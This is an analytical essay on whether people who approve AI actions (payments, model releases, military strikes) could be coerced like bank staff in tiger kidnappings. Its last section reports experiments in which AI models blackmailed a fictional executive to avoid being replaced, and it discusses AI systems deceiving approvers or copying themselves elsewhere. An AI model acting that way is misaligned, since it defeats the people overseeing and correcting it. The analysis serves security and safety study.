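The attackers would get money, so they would have the same motive as any robber. They would have more trouble keeping it than cryptocurrency thieves do, because the company's bank might block the transfer. A company that lets its agent pay in cryptocurrency loses much of this protection.

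An employee who approves an AI agent's actions may have less power than a key holder in one respect, because they can only accept or reject what the agent proposes. The men who emptied the vault in Belfast, by contrast, could take whatever was in it. If the employee can't also give the agent instructions, threatening them helps attackers only if the payment they want is already waiting for approval. In a small finance department, though, the same person may well both instruct the agent and approve its payments.

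Apart from that, people who approve AI actions closely resemble bank staff and key holders, and the resemblance has little to do with AI. An employee who confirms transfers prepared by a colleague is in much the same position as one who confirms transfers prepared by an AI agent, and what happened to bank staff and cryptocurrency holders is good evidence about both. One difference is that the agent replaces a colleague who might have questioned a sudden payment to an unknown supplier.

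### A company official who permits a model's release

Attackers could easily find out who decides on a model's release. Chief executives are public figures, and *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* announced in 2024 who would serve as Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* lists the members of the board committee that oversees safety. Formal approval requires one person at OpenAI and two at Anthropic. A large company can pay for bodyguards, but it can hardly protect everyone an executive cares about.

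The decision normally takes a long time. At Anthropic, specialists assess the risks and draft a report, other staff look for weaknesses in it, and outside experts usually comment before the two officials decide. Anthropic's rules allow a faster decision, because the company publishes these reports every three to six months and doesn't need a new one for each release. OpenAI's leadership can act without waiting for its advisory group.

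But if an official suddenly approved a model that had done badly in safety tests, many people would know that the decision made no sense. Anthropic has committed to sharing the full reports with at least 200 employees, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation. Unlike a bank employee, who can put money in a bag without help, a chief executive depends on engineers to release a model, and they can question the order.

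It is also hard to see how robbers would profit. Once a company releases a model, the attackers can use it on the same terms as any other customer, and they get nothing they could sell. They could bet on the company's share price, but they would need money up front, and well-timed trades might lead investigators to them.

A release is also easier to reverse than a bitcoin payment if the model runs only on the company's own computers. The company can withdraw the model, though it can't undo what people have already done with it. Once the company has published the weights for anyone to download, it can't withdraw the model.

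The employees who control access to unpublished weights resemble vault key holders more closely than the chief executive does. A stolen copy could be worth a great deal, and nobody could recall it. If attackers targeted an AI company, they might therefore choose someone well below the top, just as tiger kidnappers prefer supervisors to executives.

AI companies already require more than one person for this kind of access. OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by several people. Anthropic's 2024 plans also include approval by several people, along with temporary access. Coercing one employee should therefore not be enough to gain access. How much protection this adds depends on whether a coerced approver could persuade or mislead the others, as bank employees did in Dublin and Belfast.

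### An officer who authorizes a strike

An officer who accepts or rejects targets proposed by an AI system is more exposed to coercion than the finance employee in two respects. Approval may take only a moment, and nobody can undo a strike once it has hit.

Public documents make it hard to tell how many people have to agree. The Pentagon's summary mentions people who authorize the use of autonomous weapons, direct their use or operate them, and these could be three people or one. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several countries' policies on AI in targeting and offers five draft procedures for individual units. The army's formal doctrine does not yet provide such procedures.

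Some commanders are well known, but attackers would have to know which officer would be on duty when a particular target came up. Armed forces presumably guard that information better than the Northern Bank guarded its rota. The officer may work on a protected base, but their parents or grown-up children probably don't live there. The IRA exploited the same weakness in some of its proxy bombings.

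Most criminals have no use for a military strike, which would be valuable only to someone who wanted a particular target destroyed and had no easier way to destroy it. Like the finance employee, the officer may be able to approve only what the system or other staff have put forward, so the attackers would need their target to come up while they were coercing the officer. Others following the operation might intervene if the officer approved an obviously wrong target, such as a hospital, but they would be less likely to question a plausible one. The officer also has a better reason than a bank employee to refuse, because the strike would kill people.

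An attack of this kind therefore seems unlikely, though its consequences could be far worse than those of any robbery. Robbery figures can't show how often it would happen, because the people who might attempt it want different things from robbers. The figures are more relevant to what the officer would do. Training may help soldiers withstand threats to themselves, but it is much less clear that it would help them withstand a threat to their children.

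### Objections to the comparison

Nobody has publicly reported an attack in which criminals used violence to make someone approve an AI system's action. Banks and cryptocurrency holders have suffered many attacks, and their experience may still apply to AI approvers, whose posts are new and include very few of the highest importance. Suppose that ten officials have each held the power to release advanced models for three years without an attack. Even if each had faced a 10% chance of attack every year, there would have been about a 4% chance of seeing none in those 30 person-years. The true risk is probably much lower than 10% a year, but the lack of cases is weak evidence for that.

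There are far more finance employees, so the lack of known cases among them is more informative. Attacks could still have gone uncounted, because police might record one as an ordinary kidnapping or robbery without noting that an AI agent had prepared the payment. Counts of wrench attacks have the same problem.

Tiger kidnappers and wrench attackers want money, and most AI approvals don't produce any. This is a good reason to expect few robbers to attack officers and company officials, but it doesn't apply to the finance employee. It also doesn't rule out attackers with other aims, since the IRA's proxy bombs used the same method for political ends. The risk to the officer and the official depends mostly on whether a state, a political group or even an AI system would have enough to gain from coercing them.

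**Corporate security.** An AI company can spend more on security than a bank branch can. OpenAI screens and trains its personnel and monitors its systems for unusual activity. These measures help against dishonest or careless employees, but screening does little against coercion, as with bank staff, and monitoring will miss an approval that looks like any other.

Companies may also decide that some insiders are too hard to defend against. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 Security Standard, part of its protections for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. An employee threatened by a foreign intelligence service would presumably have counted as compromised.

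Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version contains a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry: once AI systems can automate AI research, companies should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the greatest access could do little to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require limits on what employees can do, including the chief executive. Controls that stop a malicious chief executive would also stop one acting under threat, so they would protect against coercion much better than guards. But Anthropic doesn't commit to following the recommendation if its competitors don't.

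**Decisions that can be reversed.** A company can sometimes withdraw a model, cancel a payment that hasn't gone through or restore a system from a backup. This considerably weakens the comparison with bank staff and key holders, because an approval that lasts only until the next day may not be worth a kidnapping. But somebody has to notice in time, and the attackers may need only a few hours, for example if the approval lets them copy data that nobody can later retrieve. Reversal protects the model official better than the finance employee, and it doesn't protect the officer once the strike has happened.

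### Approvals that cover many actions

Two features of AI approvals could make approvers more exposed than bank staff. The first is that a single approval can cover many later actions. Robbers who coerce a key holder can usually empty the vault only once, but an employee might allow an AI agent to pay a supplier for the rest of the year without asking again. A commander might authorize a weapon that then attacks several targets. At Anthropic, one risk report covers every model the company has released publicly, and it expects to analyze similar models together.

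If an approval permits *k* actions and each is worth *v* to the attackers, the approval is worth up to *kv* to them. A limit of €10,000 on each payment offers little protection if one approval covers a hundred payments, because the attackers could still take €1 million. A limit on the total would help more, as would an expiry date. Anthropic's plan to make access to weights temporary, with as few permissions as possible, applies the same principle.

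A lasting approval can help the victim too. If the payments are spread over several weeks, the employee can report the threat once the attackers have gone, and the company can cancel the remaining payments. The attackers could respond by making the agent act as fast as possible or by holding a hostage for longer. A daily limit on how much the agent can do would make it harder to rush the payments.

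### Routine approvals that nobody checks

People who approve an AI system's work all day may also stop examining it, and so may everyone around them. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that more capable systems are harder to supervise because people are less likely to notice an automated system's failures when they trust it more.

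This argument is about honest mistakes, but a coerced approver knows that something is wrong, so the danger comes from other people's inattention. If an employee confirms 300 payments a week and rejects one or two, one more confirmation is unlikely to attract attention. A second approver may also confirm the payment out of habit, without looking at it. The Dublin employee had to show his colleagues a photograph of the hostages to get their help, but an approver whose colleague agrees to everything wouldn't have to explain anything.

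If an approver barely reads requests, criminals may be able to send a false invoice instead of using violence, which is much less dangerous than holding a family captive. Force makes more sense against an approver who would spot the fraud. Training approvers to be more careful is still worthwhile, but it could lead some attackers to switch from deception to threats, unless a second person in another place must also review and approve the request.

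## Who would gain from coercing an approver, and whether an AI system could be behind it

Anyone who wants money or anything else from an approver has little reason to use violence if deception, bribery or a stolen password would work as well.

### How threats compare with cheaper methods

The most detailed published comparison is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organization RAND on how someone might steal an advanced model's weights. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 methods of attack. One is extortion, in which the attacker threatens an employee or their friends or family with physical, legal or financial harm.

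The researchers used the experts' estimates to score how likely each method was to bring a single operation closer to the weights, assuming a company with ordinary security. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. These are the scores for five of the methods:

| Method | Amateurs | Lone professionals | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ordinary state operations | Top-priority state operations |
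|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff to gain access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed passwords and other credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribery and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

By these estimates, a crime syndicate has a 60% to 80% chance of succeeding with extortion, but no more than 20% with an armed break-in. Tiger kidnappers seem to have made a similar judgment when they targeted employees instead of vaults.

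Deception scored at least as high as extortion for every type of attacker, and it is much safer for the attacker. A threatened employee knows the company is under attack and may report it. RAND points out that an attacker who deceives an employee can hide both their identity and their purpose, so a report would reveal much less. In the earlier formula for an attack's expected gain, deception has at least as good a chance of success, at a lower cost and with less risk of punishment.

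The scores are only rough opinions, and the experts disagreed more about attacks through people than about hacking. The extortion score also covers threats to reveal a secret or report an offence, so it doesn't measure how well violence works. The table gives amateurs the lowest extortion score, but according to the study's text, even minor criminals can have serious leverage over an employee. Both could be right, because a petty criminal may be able to frighten an engineer without knowing what to ask for.

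The comparison could also change as companies improve their security. Training staff to recognize deception and requiring more than a password to log in would lower the first two scores, but would do little to help an employee whose family is in danger.

RAND's update of the study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), applied the same approach to the techniques and know-how used to build models. It kept extortion on a list that had grown to 44 methods. The 20 experts at its workshop considered attacks through people the most serious category, but they stressed employees revealing information by accident, in casual conversation or at conferences.

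The 2024 study's examples of extortion concern Ukrainian intelligence officers, whose families Russia allegedly threatened to kill, and exiles under pressure from China. The 2026 study adds none. RAND therefore treats extortion of AI staff as a realistic possibility, based on what has happened to other people, rather than as something that has already happened.

A second approver also protects know-how less well than model weights, because an engineer who needs other people's consent to copy the weights can still describe a technique without it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the most emphasis on dividing up knowledge so that few people know everything, which limits what an attacker could learn from any one person.

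### Criminals after money

Robbers would be most interested in an approver who can release payments, particularly one they could not deceive or bribe. But a cryptocurrency holder with a single key is usually an easier target, and may have far more money than a finance employee can send in one payment. As long as such holders are common, a gang that knows how to find them has little reason to learn how a company's AI agents work. This would change if many companies let agents pay in cryptocurrency on one employee's approval, because that employee would be nearly as attractive a target as a wealthy holder.

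Stolen weights could be worth much more than any payment, but a gang would have to turn them into money. The most likely buyers are companies and governments, which might avoid a seller wanted for kidnapping. The gang could demand a ransom from the AI company, but the company could never be sure the gang had destroyed every copy. A gang that steals cryptocurrency doesn't have to find a buyer or negotiate with the victim afterwards, which is another reason to expect ordinary robbers to prefer it.

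### People who want revenge or an end to AI development

The most serious reported violence against an AI company's leadership had no financial motive. Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an outside gate on fire. Prosecutors say that about an hour later the same man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt at the house, according to the US Department of Justice complaint.

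Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at the headquarters. The US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that he traveled to California to kill the chief executive. He had kerosene, incendiary devices and a document titled "Your Last Warning", which argued against AI and called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors. Fortune (2026) reports that he had written about "our impending extinction".

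Moreno-Gama, who is presumed innocent, faces federal charges over the explosives and an unregistered firearm. *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (Barr, 2026) reports that local prosecutors charged him with attempting to murder both Altman and a security guard, and that gunfire struck Altman's home a few days later. The defence says he was having a mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

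The published charges don't mention any demand for access, a password or an approval. The nearest thing to a demand is in a letter to Altman at the end of the document, where the writer told him that if he survived, he should take it as a sign to redeem himself. An attacker who wanted Altman to authorize something would probably not have tried to kill him first. But the federal prosecutor left open a broader coercive aim, saying that the authorities would treat the attacks as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials.

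A second reported threat was much less serious. In November 2026, a South Korean man told Anthropic's chatbot Claude that he would blow up the company's California headquarters. Police searched his home, but AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) describes the threat as apparently a joke by someone frustrated with the chatbot's answers.

As far as anyone has reported, nobody in these cases was trying to obtain an authorization. The cases are evidence that AI executives face violence because of what their companies do, but they shouldn't count as early examples of the coercion that bank staff and cryptocurrency holders have suffered.

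Someone who wants to stop AI development could still try to force one approver to refuse a release that needs every approver's agreement, but the company could replace that person or wait until they were safe, so the delay would probably be short. An official could also be forced to order a shutdown, but others could restart the system the next day unless the order had destroyed something. Coercion works much better for getting one irreversible act than for keeping a company from doing something for years.

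Fear could affect approvers for longer than any single threat. After an attack on a colleague, an approver might resign or become reluctant to make unpopular decisions. This could happen without an attacker demanding anything, and requiring several signatures wouldn't prevent it, because all of the signers might be afraid.

### Rivals and governments

A rival company or foreign government might want a model's weights, the know-how behind it, or a particular decision. The recent case that best fits this category involved a hidden microphone.

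On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device concealed in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The following week, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who worked for OpenAI as an engineer. In *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the US Department of Justice announced that he had been charged with intercepting, or trying to intercept, conversations. OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to place more devices, but no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026).

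Prosecutors later said that the engineer had communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family and that agents had arrested him days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). This doesn't establish that the Saudi government was involved, and nobody has proved the charge. If the allegations are true, though, somebody who wanted OpenAI's secrets relied on an employee who already had access to the building. Threatening an executive would have immediately alerted the company that someone was targeting it.

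Secrecy matters less if the attacker needs to succeed only once. A government that has copied a model's weights can keep using them after the theft becomes known, just as a robber can spend bitcoin after the victim calls the police. But the company would investigate how the attacker got in, and the victim's government might retaliate. Kidnapping an executive's family abroad would be much harder to excuse than hacking, which governments routinely do to each other.

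A government runs far less risk when it threatens people on its own territory. RAND notes that states can jail people, and that such pressure can extend to relatives. If an employee of an American company has parents living under a repressive government, that government could threaten the parents, and American police could do nothing about it. The parents would be proxy victims, like the hostages in a tiger kidnapping, but their captors would be officials with no need to hide. This seems the most realistic way for a state to coerce an approver, and bodyguards for the approver would not prevent it.

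Governments have also used armed force openly against people who run computer systems. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint, according to the 2024 RAND study. The army was seizing power and had no reason to hide its role. The case is mainly relevant to approvers whose own government, or an occupying army, wants control of the system.

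A government that wants a decision rather than a secret has lawful means that criminals don't, such as passing a law, withholding a license or offering a contract. It can also gain influence by investing in the company, a method RAND lists separately from extortion. Violence is most useful when the government needs a particular person to act at a particular moment and can't wait for these methods to work, as with a military strike, but such situations are rare outside war.

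### An AI system whose action a person is blocking

An AI system could in principle be the party seeking the approval. Suppose a person refuses to let an agent take an action its goal requires. To get that person to agree through violence, the agent would have to choose coercion, find something to threaten them with, and have people carry out the threat. There is experimental evidence on the first step, much less on the second, and very little on the third.

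**Choosing coercion.** In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which describes experiments in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive. Researchers gave each model control of a company's email account and a goal, such as serving American interests. The model then read emails showing that the company was changing direction, that an executive called Kyle planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that Kyle was having an affair.

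Kyle was in much the same position as an approver, because he could decide whether the replacement went ahead. In an early demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed five options with their pros and cons. It chose blackmail, even though it had noted that blackmail might backfire and would leave evidence.

The researchers went on to test 16 models with a text-only version of the scenario, running each 100 times. The models blackmailed Kyle at these rates:

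| Developer | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 96%, Sonnet 3.6 87%, Sonnet 3.5 86%, Sonnet 4 79%, Sonnet 3.7 65%, Opus 3 51%, Haiku 3.5 10% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash 96%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 95% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 80%, GPT-4.5 Preview 67%, GPT-4o 15% |
| xAI | Grok 3 Beta 80% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 79% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B 9% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick 0% |

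A low rate isn't necessarily reassuring, since a small addition to the instructions raised Llama 4 Maverick's from 0% to 12%. Some models behaved harmfully when threatened with replacement, even by a model with the same goals. Some also did so when there was a conflict over goals but no threat. The researchers saw no such behavior when there was neither a threat nor a conflict. Telling the models not to do these things often failed to stop them.

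One objection is that the researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few options. They wrote the emails to suggest that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody who could overrule him was reachable, and that his likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic acknowledged that it had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", as Fortune (2025) reports, and said that real deployments usually offer better alternatives. It also knew of no such case outside a test.

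The objection is right that a 96% rate in a scenario with no other options is almost no evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. But it doesn't refute the main finding, which is that models trained to refuse harmful requests could decide on blackmail without anyone suggesting it. Claude also blackmailed more often when it had stated that the situation was real than when it had stated that it was a test, the opposite of what one would expect if it had merely been playing along with an artificial story. Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, took the results as a sign that AI systems acting against people for their own ends were no longer only science fiction.

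Newer models do much better on this test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic changed its training after the experiments. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero. Part of the new training used stories in which AI characters face similar dilemmas, behave well and give their reasons.

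This is real progress, but the training stories resemble the test, so a perfect score may not carry over to situations that look different. The result also applies only to Anthropic's models. A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), describes four failures other than blackmail in advanced models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling, and coaching whistleblowers.

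That is roughly what one would expect if deception is easier and less risky than coercion for AI systems too. An approver often depends on the agent's own description of what it proposes to do, so a misleading description may be enough to get approval. A threat would reveal that the system had turned against the people in charge of it, who could then switch it off. A human robber can flee, but an AI system running on a company's own computers would still be there when the employee reported the threat. Coercion would make sense for such a system mainly if one approval let it do something quick and irreversible, such as copying itself elsewhere.

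The experiments made finding leverage easy, because the researchers had put evidence of the affair in the inbox. Some models could recognize a person's weakness and use it, but the experiments don't show how well a model would do if it had to search for one.

An agent that manages a company's email may come across private information during its normal work, as the fictional agent did. Anthropic concluded that companies should be cautious about giving models access to sensitive information with little human oversight. A sensible precaution is to keep the approver's personal data away from the agent that requests approval. That would help against blackmail and make it harder for a criminal who took over the agent to learn about the approver.

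**Acting in the physical world.** Kyle could have stopped the blackmail by admitting the affair, but a threat of violence requires somebody who can carry it out or at least convince the victim that they can. In the 1990s, robbers who only pretended to hold a hostage got money from some bank employees, so an AI system might frighten an approver without hiring anyone. An approver who could phone their family would soon discover the bluff.

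The system would need people to carry out a threat rather than bluff. An agent with a budget could pay somebody to run an errand, as any online customer can, but this would be weak evidence that it could direct a kidnapping. Someone who delivers a parcel for a stranger has no reason to suspect or report a crime, whereas a person asked to take a hostage knows what they are doing, risks many years in prison, and can betray whoever hired them.

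### What remotely organized attacks show

The attacks on cryptocurrency holders show that an organizer need not be present, as in the French attacks that men allegedly directed from prison. It would make little difference to a crew that never meets its organizer whether the messages came from a prisoner or a computer program.

But those organizers had advantages that an AI system would lack. Their local coordinators knew whom to recruit, and a crew might fear an organizer's friends or trust the organizer's reputation for paying. Threatening reluctant recruits also takes people who can carry out the threat. An AI system would have to acquire all this from nothing, or persuade a human criminal to provide it. That criminal would then probably be the real organizer, with motives of their own.

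The cases are also poor evidence that anyone can do this undetected. Police can arrest and question anyone an organizer hires, which is how investigators reached the alleged prison ring. We know about these organizers because they were caught, and others may have escaped notice, so the true detection rate is unknown. That uncertainty does not suggest that an AI system would avoid detection better than experienced criminals.

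An AI system might be easier to detect in one way, because the company that runs it can keep records of what it writes. In the South Korean case, a threat that a man had made only to a chatbot led to a police raid. But companies don't always notice what their systems are doing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July 2026, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Those agents used hacking, which they could do without recruiting anyone.
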